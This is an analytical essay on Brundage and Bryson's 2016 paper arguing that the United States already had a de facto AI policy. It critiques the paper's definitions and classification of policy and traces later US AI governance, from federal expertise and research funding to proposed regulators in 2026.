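# Brundage and Bryson's "Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" (2016) and the claim that AI policy already exists

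## What is the paper, and what prompted it?

Miles Brundage and Joanna Bryson posted the short essay "Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" on 29 August 2016 on arXiv, an online repository where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal. The essay is about AI policy, meaning the rules governments set for artificial intelligence, the research they fund, and the expertise they build or fail to build. Brundage and Bryson argued that the United States already had a kind of AI policy, a patchwork of measures that few officials had written with AI in mind. They thought the country should study and improve that patchwork instead of debating whether to start making AI policy.

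### The authors and the text

Brundage was then a doctoral candidate at Arizona State University, in a programme on the human and social dimensions of science and technology. Bryson was a reader in AI at the University of Bath in England, roughly equivalent to a tenured associate professor in the United States. She was also a visiting fellow at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, where her theme was "Public Goods and Artificial Intelligence", according to her curriculum vitae (Bryson 2025). In February 2014 the online magazine Slate had already published an article they wrote together, "Why Watson Is Real Artificial Intelligence", which defended the IBM system that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!. Bryson later sat on Brundage's doctoral committee.

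The Arizona connection very likely explains what Brundage and Bryson meant when they asked for AI governance to become more "anticipatory". The US National Science Foundation supported Brundage's work on the essay through the Virtual Institute for Responsible Innovation, part of a movement he describes at length in his dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Scholars at Arizona State had studied the social side of nanotechnology and developed an approach they called anticipatory governance, in which institutions think through several plausible futures for a technology while people can still shape it, without having to predict which one will arrive.

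Brundage and Bryson wrote for policymakers and the general public. The essay ends with a short reading list that ranges from *The Second Machine Age*, a popular book on the economics of digital technology, to a British research council's principles for robotics. They argue from examples and from the history of other technologies, mainly energy and the human genome, rather than from a survey, dataset or experiment, so the strength of their argument depends on their examples and definitions.

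*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* seems to exist only as an arXiv text, and nothing suggests that it went through peer review. Bryson's website lists the essay under 2017 and still labels it a draft (Bryson, 2017). Her 2025 curriculum vitae does not include it among her journal articles or her commissioned reports and chapters. Brundage cites only the arXiv version in his dissertation of December 2019, although he would have had good reason to cite a journal or magazine version if one had appeared by then.

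### Washington in 2016

The essay came out during an unusually busy year for AI. In March, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), called the result a major milestone for the field. Brundage and Bryson cite a Slate article that recommended Lee's conduct in defeat as a model for regulators facing AI.

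On 3 May, seven weeks after the last game, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced four public workshops on AI. Darrow (2016), in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, took this as a sign that AI had become a prominent topic. The trade news site ExecutiveGov, in *Ed Felten*, listed workshops in Seattle, Washington DC, Pittsburgh and New York between 24 May and 7 July. The official announcement, which Robohub reproduced in *White House launches public workshops on AI issues*, had the modest aims of starting a public conversation and collecting material for a report later in the year. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computer scientists and co-hosted one of the events, counted five in the end.

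In June the same office formally requested comments on how the country should prepare for AI. Felten and Lyons (2016), two of its officials, published the 161 responses on 6 September. Brundage and Bryson had posted their essay eight days earlier, while the White House was still considering advice and before it had committed itself to anything. They noted this in the text and hoped that officials would take up some of their recommendations when they moved on to bolder steps. Brundage had also written a separate blog post about how the workshops engaged the public.

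The White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 12 October with 23 policy recommendations and a companion plan for federal research. Congress acted last. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) announced a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", to be held on 30 November before the subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. The subcommittee's chairman was Ted Cruz of Texas, whose office described it as the first congressional hearing solely on AI in a press release, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. The five witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, a cancer centre in Texas and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and none came from a regulatory agency. Cruz told them that Congress had to "begin to learn"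 about the technology's implications. The hearing took place three months after the essay, so it cannot have prompted it, but it does show that legislators thought they were only starting to learn about AI.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had hosted the first of the White House workshops, and Brundage and Bryson adapted their proposal for a federal AI agency from his work. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) found no hearings on AI in either chamber of Congress before 2016. (He places the November hearing in the Joint Economic Committee, which held a different one, on robots and automation; the Commerce Committee's notice is the better authority.) The concerns were older, though. In 1960 some people urged John F. Kennedy to hold a conference on robots and labour, but he declined. Others later called for a Federal Automation Commission, which was never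 set up. By Calo's account, Japan and the European Union were, if anything, further along than the United States in making formal policy.

Hearings and workshops show how much attention a government is paying to a technology, but a government can affect a technology for decades without holding a hearing on it. Whether the United States had been doing this with AI depends partly on what counts as AI.

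### What counts as AI

Brundage and Bryson defined intelligence by what a system does. They started by defining an agent as anything that changes its environment, so even a chemical can be one. Bryson used the same definition in *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, her first blog post as a Princeton fellow. An agent is intelligent only if it acts in a way that suits its circumstances. Brundage later adapted the essay's definition of AI for his dissertation, where it reads "digital systems that respond appropriately to uncertain opportunities and affordances in their environment", often with the help of learning. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible.

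The essay's definition of AI does not require a machine to resemble a person. It covers a search engine, which has to infer from two or three ambiguous words which pages somebody wants, and route-planning software, which picks a road using incomplete traffic information. The word "uncertain" in Brundage's later version excludes other software, such as a payroll program that looks up a tax rate in a complete table, because it has all the information it needs and computes the same answer every time. Bryson used a still broader definition in *The past decade and future of AI's Impact on Society*, counting as AI any artefact that people use to detect contexts or to act in response to them, which, read literally, would include a thermostat.

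Calo observes that some people would count a spam filter as AI, while others keep the term for something as complex as the guidance software of a fully driverless car. The definition affects the essay's claim that AI policy already exists. Someone who counts search engines will find that a great deal of law and public money already applied to AI in 2016, while someone who reserves the word for future machines will find almost none. Brundage maintained in the dissertation that the definition matters little, because his own and the common alternative (systems that do what would take intelligence in a human or an animal) include nearly the same things. That seems right about those two definitions, but it doesn't answer a reader who thinks that nothing yet built counts as AI. The 2014 article on Watson was aimed at such readers.

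The paper pairs its broad definition of AI with the claim that AI is a general purpose technology, the economists' term for an invention, such as electricity, that can raise productivity across many or all industries. Brundage and Bryson repeated the computer scientist Andrew Ng's description of AI as "the new electricity". They added a warning, which people who repeat the phrase tend to leave out, that a widely useful technology does not spread everywhere by itself. Electricity took decades to reach some markets, and more than a billion people still had no access to it when Brundage and Bryson wrote.

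In the dissertation, Brundage considered whether AI meets the economists' own tests. One well-known list requires a fairly distinct technological core, plenty of room for improvement, a variety of uses, and effects that spill over into other fields. The economists who drew it up found only about two dozen technologies in history that qualified. AI does well on the last three criteria, but it is doubtful that it has a distinct core, since the field is a collection of rather different methods, from searching through trees of possible moves to learning by trial and error. Some economists have avoided this problem by arguing only for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that lay behind most of the decade's advances. Others use a looser test, which requires only that a technology be pervasive, improvable and able to set off further inventions, and they count AI without hesitation.

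Brundage also separated two meanings of "general" that are easy to confuse. A technique may be general because people can adapt it to many settings, as they have with image recognition in medicine, policing and photo albums. A single system may also be general because it performs many different tasks with little extra work for each. The 2016 essay's argument depends only on the first meaning. A technology used in transport, medicine and finance is awkward for a government organised by sector, because officials who have little else in common will all have to deal with it.

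### Policy, regulation and the difficulty of governing AI

Brundage and Bryson wrote "Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" in reply to prominent people who had said it was too early for AI policy, among them Andrew McAfee, who co-wrote *The Second Machine Age*. Their reply depends on distinguishing policy from regulation. They used "policy" to mean the decisions that societies make, through their governments, about what to permit and what to encourage. Regulation, meaning binding rules on what people and firms may do, is one part of that. A research grant or a decision to hire engineers into a ministry is also policy, though it forbids nothing. A person can thus oppose new rules for AI in 2016 and still want a better AI policy, but can hardly claim that a government which pays for much of the basic research has no policy at all.

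A year later, Calo preferred the word "policy" for similar reasons. Policy leaves room for new laws without requiring them. He doubted that general legislation on AI was wise or even feasible so early, but thought it was clearly time to plan and build expertise. He distrusted the alternatives because ethical codes carry no penalties, which is one reason companies like them, and because much writing on "governance" assumes that authority should pass from the state to other bodies, in this case the industry itself. Brundage and Bryson, by contrast, used "governance" freely. Brundage later defined it as authoritative human decision-making about some subject, which includes private codes of conduct as well as law, so public policy is only part of it.

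They also thought that AI would be harder to govern than most technologies, for three reasons. First, AI can do tasks that machines could not do before, and existing rules are often written as if only humans do them; a traffic code, for instance, is written for a human driver. Second, even the people who build an AI system cannot fully predict its exact actions. Early in the fifth game, for example, AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake, and Hassabis, whose company had made the program, could write afterwards only that it might have been a creative and effective new move. Third, people respond socially to machines that behave in lifelike ways and can grow fond of them, which complicates any rule that treats such a machine as an ordinary product.

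These reasons are not equally strong. New machines have been taking over human tasks since the Industrial Revolution, and legislatures have caught up, if slowly. On unpredictability, Brundage conceded in the dissertation, when discussing how people would use AI, that every technology has unforeseen applications to some extent and that this does not make it ungovernable. Attachment is the reason most specific to AI and robots, though it matters far more for a companion robot than for a route planner. By 2019 Brundage was instead emphasizing AI's generality, the concentration of talent, data and computing power in few hands, and how cheaply anyone can copy a finished system and run it at scale. Of these, only generality features much in the 2016 essay.

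Brundage and Bryson did not conclude from any of the three reasons that governments should wait. If AI is hard to govern and officials are already making decisions that affect it, then those officials are making hard decisions, possibly without knowing it. Brundage and Bryson therefore asked how the United States was already governing AI, not whether it should, and how that governance could become more "informed, integrated, effective, and anticipatory".

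## Why did the authors say AI policy already existed, and does the argument work?

Brundage and Bryson were replying to two public remarks from 2015. Andrew McAfee, who studies digital technology and business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted on Twitter that it was "way too early" for explicit AI policy. Demis Hassabis told the BBC that it was "much too early to think about regulation", as Ahmed reported in *Google's Demis Hassabis*. Brundage and Bryson said that people who want to wait often argue that AI is still in its early stages and that misguided policy could hamper its development and so deprive society of its benefits.

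### The two reasons for waiting

Brundage and Bryson responded to the claim that AI was immature by saying that people already used it constantly. Alphabet, Google's parent, had become the world's largest company by market value, which they attributed to its use of AI to deliver search results and advertisements. Uber and Lyft drivers followed routes that software calculated using methods from AI research, some of them decades old. These examples are fair given the essay's broad definition of AI, and they refute the idea that there was nothing yet to govern.

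They do not refute what Hassabis said. He told Ahmed that "general AI", roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, was still in its infancy, and he objected to regulation on the grounds that nobody yet knew the right things to regulate. In embryology, he said, there is "physical stuff", and people can ask whether they want it. For AI, he expected researchers to need about another decade of empirical work on how to build systems that pursue goals and what values to give them. The commercial success of a search engine has little bearing on that. Hassabis did, however, want people to debate the concerns straight away.

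A reader can also accept all of the essay's examples and still want the government to wait. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) listed spam filters, automated trading programs and Apple's assistant Siri as AI that people already used. But they called the technology "nascent" and recommended what they called permissionless innovation. Under this approach, people may try new technologies by default and the government deals with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case beforehand that an invention will do serious harm. They modeled this on American internet policy in the 1990s.

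Brundage and Bryson responded to the worry that policy would stifle AI by arguing that policy includes much more than restrictive regulation. Even regulation, they said, can help innovators, for instance by setting standards that let companies in different industries work together. They added that policy may matter most while a technology is young. Carvão (2024), a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, later went further and argued that regulation is necessary to give companies a reason to research how to contain catastrophic risks.

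This is enough to show that rules need not slow a technology down. But people who worry about stifling AI are worried about particular rules, and the essay does not examine any. Thierer and colleagues examined the White House's May 2016 recommendation of "equal opportunity by design", under which engineers would build safeguards against discrimination into data systems from the first step. They feared that this would let regulators supervise every stage of writing and testing code. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) describe the more general concern that innovators usually have too little incentive to begin with, and that overly strong regulation makes the shortfall worse and discourages experiments. Pointing out that research grants are also policy does not answer these concerns.

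### Three kinds of existing policy

Most of Brundage and Bryson's argument is descriptive. They called the existing patchwork "de facto AI policy" and divided it into direct, indirect and AI-relevant types.

Direct AI policy is aimed specifically at AI-based technologies. They considered federal research funding perhaps the most significant example, with much of the money coming from defence and intelligence agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a substantial amount from the National Science Foundation. By their account government grants supported the graduate work of Google's founders and the research behind Siri, and a DARPA competition for driverless cars helped to bring in the corporate investment that followed. The White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, supports them on the general point: federal money had been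 the main support for fundamental American AI research for most of the field's history. (One of their examples is wrong. They say that a government grant paid for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, but the money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity.)

The other direct policies they cite are laws, rules and official positions. Several states had laws on testing driverless cars and on the role a human must play in driving them. The federal Department of Transportation had agreed, when Alphabet asked, that the company's autonomous cars could count as drivers for legal purposes. There were federal, state and local rules for drones. The Department of Defense had stated its position on lethal autonomous weapons several times, though it left ambiguities. In October the White House said that agencies were still working on a single government-wide policy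 on these weapons.

Indirect AI policy is nominally about something else, or about technology in general, but still affects AI. Patent law influences which AI products companies develop and who can use them. Liability law determines how much a company may have to pay when its system malfunctions, which can influence the state or country where it tests the system. Tax credits make research cheaper. A higher minimum wage makes workers more expensive relative to machines, so employers have more reason to automate.

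AI-relevant policy is policy that officials would make better if they knew where AI was heading, even though it neither targets AI nor affects it much. Brundage and Bryson's main examples were general education and health. They said that schools were planning for the next 15 or 20 years largely as if nothing would change, and that health officials were still catching up with electronic records and had not begun to consider how robots might affect costs. They also included urban planning, because wages make up most of the cost of public transport and driverless vehicles could eliminate many of those wages.

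Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in an American city. It first needs permission to test them on public roads, and state law may require a human to sit ready to take over. Legislators wrote those rules for automated driving, so the rules are direct policy.

If a driverless taxi hits a cyclist, liability law helps to decide whether the operator, the carmaker or the software supplier pays. A company that expects to pay may add sensors, wait another year or start in a different state. Liability law is indirect policy, because courts and legislatures developed most of it long before anyone built a driverless car, but it can still affect where and when the taxis appear. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan mentioned the future of liability as a subject for legislators at a Joint Economic Committee hearing, *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016), three months before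 the essay.

Meanwhile the city may be deciding whether to build a tram line that will run for 40 years. Its decision makes almost no difference to whether engineers can build a driverless car. But if driverless taxis become cheap, the line may carry far fewer passengers than the planners expect, so they need to know about AI. This makes the transit plan AI-relevant, but if the planners respond by reserving kerb space for driverless taxis, they have started to make direct policy.

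### Problems with the classification

The scheme depends on two separate questions, whether a policy is aimed at AI and whether it affects AI. Brundage and Bryson define direct policy by its aim, but they discuss privacy regulation among the direct policies because of its effects, since modern AI draws heavily on large datasets. A law on how hospitals may share patient records is aimed at protecting patients, so it is indirect by the essay's own definition. Drone rules are doubtful as an example of direct policy for a similar reason, since many drones have a human pilot and no AI, as Brundage and Bryson acknowledge.

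The confusion over privacy arises easily because privacy policy can affect AI so much. A World Economic Forum article (2018) called data the biggest constraint on AI in many settings, and concluded that privacy policy has a "direct impact" on organisations' ability to build it. The article divided AI policy differently, into policies that influence how AI spreads and policies that deal with its consequences, such as lost jobs and reduced competition. This division does not depend on what legislators were aiming at, which is useful because their aim is not always clear. According to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, AI has no sharp boundary, and people tend to stop calling a problem AI once they know how to solve it, so a law aimed at AI in one decade may look like a law about ordinary data processing in the next.

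Brundage and Bryson say that education belongs in two of their categories. College courses in computer science affect how many people can build AI, while the rest of the curriculum should take account of what AI will do to jobs. This overlap is less of a problem than it seems, because the categories make more sense as ways a policy can be connected with AI than as separate groups of laws.

AI-relevant policy is harder to defend as a kind of AI policy. Brundage and Bryson introduce de facto AI policy as a patchwork of policies "impacting the field's development", yet they include AI-relevant policies, which by definition do not significantly affect that development. A school curriculum that ignores AI is not evidence that the United States was already governing AI. If anything, it is evidence that officials were not thinking about AI when they should have been.

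The indirect category has the opposite problem, because it is hard to say what it excludes. If minimum wage laws count because they change the relative cost of workers and machines, then so do interest rates, payroll taxes and immigration rules. By the same reasoning, the United States has a de facto policy on forklifts. Almost any economic policy affects a general purpose technology somehow, so we learn little from the claim that AI policy already exists beyond the fact that the country has economic policies.

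The best reply is that the label is meant to show officials where they need knowledge of AI, so it does not have to mark off a separate field. A Department of Labor economist estimating how a higher minimum wage will affect employment should know which tasks machines can now perform. A judge or legislator dealing with liability should know that an AI system's makers cannot always predict what it will do. Somebody who looked only at laws with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss both needs. This makes even the AI-relevant category useful, whatever it should be called. But an official with two AI experts to assign also needs to know which policies matter most. Brundage and Bryson list the minimum wage beside liability law, and they do not rank the policies or estimate how much each one matters.

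### Does it follow that waiting was a mistake?

Brundage and Bryson conclude that they have "refuted" the claim that it is too early for the government to intervene. They rely on AI's existing impact and on the policies already in place. The part that relies on existing policy runs roughly as follows:

1. Policy consists of a government's decisions about what to permit and what to encourage.
2. The US government had already made many decisions of this kind that affected AI.
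3. Therefore the United States already had an AI policy.
4. Therefore it could not be too early for AI policy.

The last step does not follow, because a state that has passed a driverless-car law may have passed it too soon. The conclusion also requires "AI policy" to mean the same thing throughout the argument, but the meaning changes. McAfee's remark was about explicit AI policy. Patent law and the minimum wage are not explicit AI policy, so only the direct category is relevant to his remark.

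The McAfee quotation is also misleading because it is cut short. The essay's note gives his words as "explicit AI policy / regulation", but the main text ends the quotation at "policy". The slash suggests that he was using the two words more or less interchangeably, to mean new rules. Brundage and Bryson complain in the same passage that people often reduce policy to regulation, but by cutting the phrase they made McAfee sound opposed to policy in their own wide sense, though he was not. At the Joint Economic Committee hearing in May 2016, he asked Congress for changes in education, immigration, entrepreneurship, infrastructure and original research, and said that companies tend to invest too little in fundamental work. He and Mustafa Suleyman, of Hassabis's company DeepMind, also signed MIT Technology Review's *Open Letter on the Digital Economy*, which recommended much the same list. Hassabis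 himself had spoken only of regulation.

Other sceptics of the time combined the two positions. In *Which Policies Will Foster the Growth of Artificial Intelligence?* (2016), a public comment dated five weeks before the essay, the American Action Forum named liability rules and trade among the things that would affect AI's progress. It asked the government to consider the costs of such rules and to intervene only where it could demonstrate a benefit. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted more public money for research on AI's economic and social effects but opposed mandatory safety standards. After the election it urged the new Congress to start from "regulatory forbearance". All of this is consistent with the existence of de facto AI policy.

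Restraint can count as a policy under the essay's definition. Thierer (2020) described the Obama and Trump administrations as sharing a "light-touch" approach that put the growth of AI ahead of pre-emptive restrictions. According to Winter and Bullock's summary in *Radical Optionality*, Thierer thinks the government should enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning non-binding guidance and standards. Brundage and Bryson could fairly call that an AI policy, but they would need a separate argument to show that it was a bad one.

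The argument does rule out the idea that a government stays neutral by waiting. If patent, liability and tax law already influence the direction of AI, leaving them alone continues that influence, and officials who do so should know what they are choosing. This is worth establishing, but it falls well short of refuting McAfee and Hassabis.

Their later statements illustrate the difference. McAfee told Lindsey (2026), in *The future of innovation, with Andrew McAfee*, that Europe's labour laws, taxes and privacy regulation had held back its technology companies. All three would count as de facto AI policy, and he wanted less of it. Hassabis changed his position, and in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body to test the most capable AI models, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.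 Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In 2015 he had expected it to take about a decade to learn what to regulate, so the proposal came close to his own schedule and does not show that he was wrong to call regulation premature then.

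### Three claims that need different evidence

"Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence" tends not to distinguish between three claims: that AI policy existed, that it was inadequate, and that the country needed new institutions to improve it. Separating these claims resolves much of the difficulty.

A few good examples are enough to show that AI policy existed, and research funding and driverless-car laws are good examples. Brundage and Bryson also wanted readers to appreciate the "breadth and depth" of the patchwork, which requires more evidence. They don't list the agencies involved, count the relevant laws or give a figure for federal spending on AI research, so readers don't learn how big the patchwork was or which agency was responsible for the most important parts.

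Brundage and Bryson offer less evidence that existing policy was inadequate. Their "telling example" is that the Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate reports of Toyota cars accelerating by themselves. They took this as a sign that the government had too few experts and had spread them across too many agencies. That may be right, but the case concerned a car's control system, which need not have involved AI, and it could also show that the government had the experts and was able to share them between agencies. On education and health, they mostly assert that officials were failing to plan, though they acknowledge exceptions such as the National Institutes of Health's spending on robotics. Most agencies probably were failing to plan in 2016, but the paper does not include a survey of them.

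Brundage and Bryson support their call for new institutions with Calo's earlier case for a federal robotics commission and a brief appeal to history, which they say shows that new agencies can help concentrate expertise and clarify responsibilities. Their own classification gives them a better reason. If officials in transport, health and education all need to understand the same technology, one office could do much of the learning for all of them. Still, an inadequate policy does not by itself justify a new agency. Brundage and Bryson also wanted the government to hire more AI experts, and a Department of Transportation with enough experts of its own might not have needed to ask anyone else.

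## What did the paper ask the US government to do, and what has been done?

Brundage and Bryson made recommendations about the government's AI expertise, its research funding, the spread of AI to places that companies might neglect, and planning for the future.

### A commission and better hiring

Their example of missing expertise, the Toyota investigation, comes from Ryan Calo. After drivers reported unintended acceleration in 2009 and 2010, Congress wanted to know whether the electronic throttle was at fault. NASA engineers spent about ten months examining the circuits and software. They found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous cases, and the Department of Transportation blamed sticking pedals and floor mats. In 2013, however, an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for one crash after a software expert testified against the company. Self-driving cars will be harder for the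 department to investigate, and it already had to borrow engineers to check a throttle.

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, Calo had proposed a commission that would mainly advise other agencies, legislators and courts, but would also support research and bring experts together. Brundage and Bryson wanted to extend the proposal to AI and call the body the Federal AI and Robotics Commission. They accepted that many agencies needed their own AI experts, so the commission would centralise only part of the government's knowledge.

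Brundage and Bryson left open the proposed agency's powers and its place in government, and referred readers to other designs that differ a great deal from Calo's. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, had proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. A company could sell an uncertified system, but it would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning a victim would not have to prove negligence. Certification would limit the company's liability. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" went further and proposed an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to prove that certain complex and dangerous algorithms were safe and effective before selling them. Brundage and Bryson's general appeal to the history of new agencies does not help much in choosing between Calo's advisory body and Tutt's agency, since someone could support the first and strongly oppose the second.

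A commission would not by itself make more experts willing to work for the government. Brundage and Bryson blamed low pay, slow hiring and lack of prestige for the shortage. Their model for pay and hiring speed was ARPA-E, an agency that funds risky energy research and has legal authority to hire top people quickly at competitive salaries. They cited the US Digital Service as a model for prestige, because this White House unit had attracted technologists with the promise of fixing public services. They thought the executive branch could do some of this alone, but hiring on a large scale might need a new law.

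The government did have trouble competing with industry pay for AI experts. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) cites an estimate that 60 per cent of new American PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and fewer than 2 per cent into government.

### Offices, orders and what agencies did with them

Congress has not created the commission, but it has created several smaller bodies, mostly in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a National AI Initiative Office to support federal work on AI, an interagency committee to coordinate it, and an outside advisory committee that produced more than 30 reports between 2022 and 2024. Another law set up a centre in the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, to help other agencies adopt AI. None of these laws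 established broad powers to regulate AI. By July 2025 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), had counted ten groups that oversaw or advised on federal AI, and 94 government-wide AI requirements.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho tested whether agencies met such requirements. They chose three binding measures from Donald Trump's first term: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They divided the texts into 45 duties by looking for instructions such as "shall publish". In October and November 2022, they searched public records for evidence that officials had carried out each duty. When a duty was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

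| Measure | Implemented | Could not be verified | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 duties | 27% | 58% | 16% |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Order on trustworthy AI (2020) | 13% | 75% | 13% |
| Order on AI leadership (2019) | 39% | 57% | 4% |

The middle column is large, and agencies may have done things that they did not publish, so the result does not establish a failure rate of 73 per cent. Some of the clear failures concerned hiring. The act required the Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal employment policy, to create a formal job category for AI and to estimate how many employees in that category each agency needed. Both were due by July 2022, and Lawrence and colleagues found that the office had done neither.

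They also examined two duties that applied across the government. The first required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan listing their legal authority over AI and any rules they intended to make. Five of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan had done so. The Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 relevant statutes and four planned actions, while the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Transportation, which oversees driverless cars, had published nothing. The Toyota case may have shown that the department lacked expertise, and the missing plan suggests that 11 years later it had not even reviewed its authority over AI.

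The second duty was to publish an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI. Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory for 76 per cent of 220 agencies, but many of those may have had no AI to list. They therefore looked separately at 49 agencies known from an earlier survey to use AI, and 47 per cent of these had no inventory either. Some published inventories had obvious gaps. For example, Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its facial recognition system for travellers, but its parent department's inventory omitted it.

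Lawrence, Cui and Ho attribute the results mainly to a shortage of experts and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions, since the White House had never clearly told agencies which of them had to comply. The study does not show how much each cause contributed, and it does not include a comparison with orders on other subjects, which agencies may neglect just as often. Officials may also have ignored one order because Trump signed it in the last weeks of his term. Several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, posted inventories or explanations after the results came out in December 2022, so embarrassment or a reminder was apparently enough to get some agencies to act.

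Since then agencies have appointed chief AI officers, and the role has continued under a new president. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared the Biden administration's 2024 rules for federal use of AI with the Trump administration's 2025 replacement. Both sets of rules gave these officers the power to waive safeguards on the riskiest systems. Some officers are career officials with technical staff, while others hold the post on top of an unrelated job, and there is no common standard for their qualifications or resources. Most agencies published compliance plans in the autumn of 2025. The General Services Administration has a team that reviews risky uses, but a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington DC was still working out its procedures.

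Meanwhile, demand for expertise has grown. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The agencies GAO examined were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* mentions talent gaps among the obstacles to federal AI procurement.

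Recruitment has been erratic. The Biden White House said in October 2024 that a hiring drive had brought in more than 250 AI specialists. In January 2025 Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and attached it to Elon Musk's cost-cutting campaign, and dozens of its staff soon resigned or lost their jobs. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two years each, at expected salaries of $150,000 to $200,000. Like ARPA-E, Tech Force would hire people for fixed terms. This brings in people with current knowledge, but their regular departures make it harder for the government to accumulate expertise.

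### The task force and the bills of 2026

In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort on AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its other leaders include Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, who is building a system for AI companies to warn the government of security breaches and similar problems. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. By December six companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year, according to Stan (2026) in *White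 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

This is the closest the executive branch has come to a single body for coordinating AI policy, but it differs from the commission in ways that affect its expertise. Its leaders have other demanding jobs, and they have 120 days to answer questions that Brundage and Bryson wanted a lasting agency to study. It has also focused on the companies that build the most advanced models, while the commission they described would have spent much of its time with transport or health officials who had never dealt with such a company.

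Three proposals in Congress would create a new, permanent regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The regulator would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

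The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable when a model took unintended actions against other people. The government could also limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities and require human oversight of AI research that might otherwise run by itself. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

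MONITOR's approval requirement is much closer to Tutt's agency than to Calo's, though the resemblance is not evidence of borrowing. All three proposals would give the regulator far more power than Calo wanted for his commission, but over a much smaller part of AI. None would do much for a school board or a transit planner. None is law, and recent experience suggests caution about their chances. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

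### Research funding and the lesson of the genome project

Brundage and Bryson wanted a substantially larger share of federal AI research money to come from civilian agencies. They said defence and intelligence funding was often useful but less likely to address problems in health or energy, and that some researchers accepted it reluctantly because they had few other options. Private money was plentiful, but research on the effects of commercial AI needed a more neutral funder that answered to voters.

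They did not name a target share. They also noted that much of the government's AI funding supported general methods and trained people who could then work in almost any field, which weakens the case for civilian money a little. A graduate student on a Pentagon grant, for example, may later build medical software. Neutrality is the stronger reason for civilian money, because neither a defence agency nor an AI company has much reason to fund studies of how commercial AI affects the public.

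The White House put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion for 2015, without separating civilian from military work. Trump's 2019 order required research agencies to make AI a priority, and the government now reports this spending each year alongside the president's budget. The first report showed a request of $973.5 million for non-defence agencies in 2020. Congress has since backed a network of National AI Research Institutes through the National Science Foundation, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added support for AI research and technical standards. These measures expand civilian research, but the civilian share may not have grown, because it also depends on defence and intelligence spending, some of which is secret.

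The second funding proposal was for work on AI ethics, policy and safety, which researchers mostly did in their own time or with private money. Brundage and Bryson thought the government should pay for it as a public good, which benefits everyone and which companies therefore tend to underfund. The work they listed included ways to control advanced AI systems safely, methods for understanding how systems work, and forecasting.

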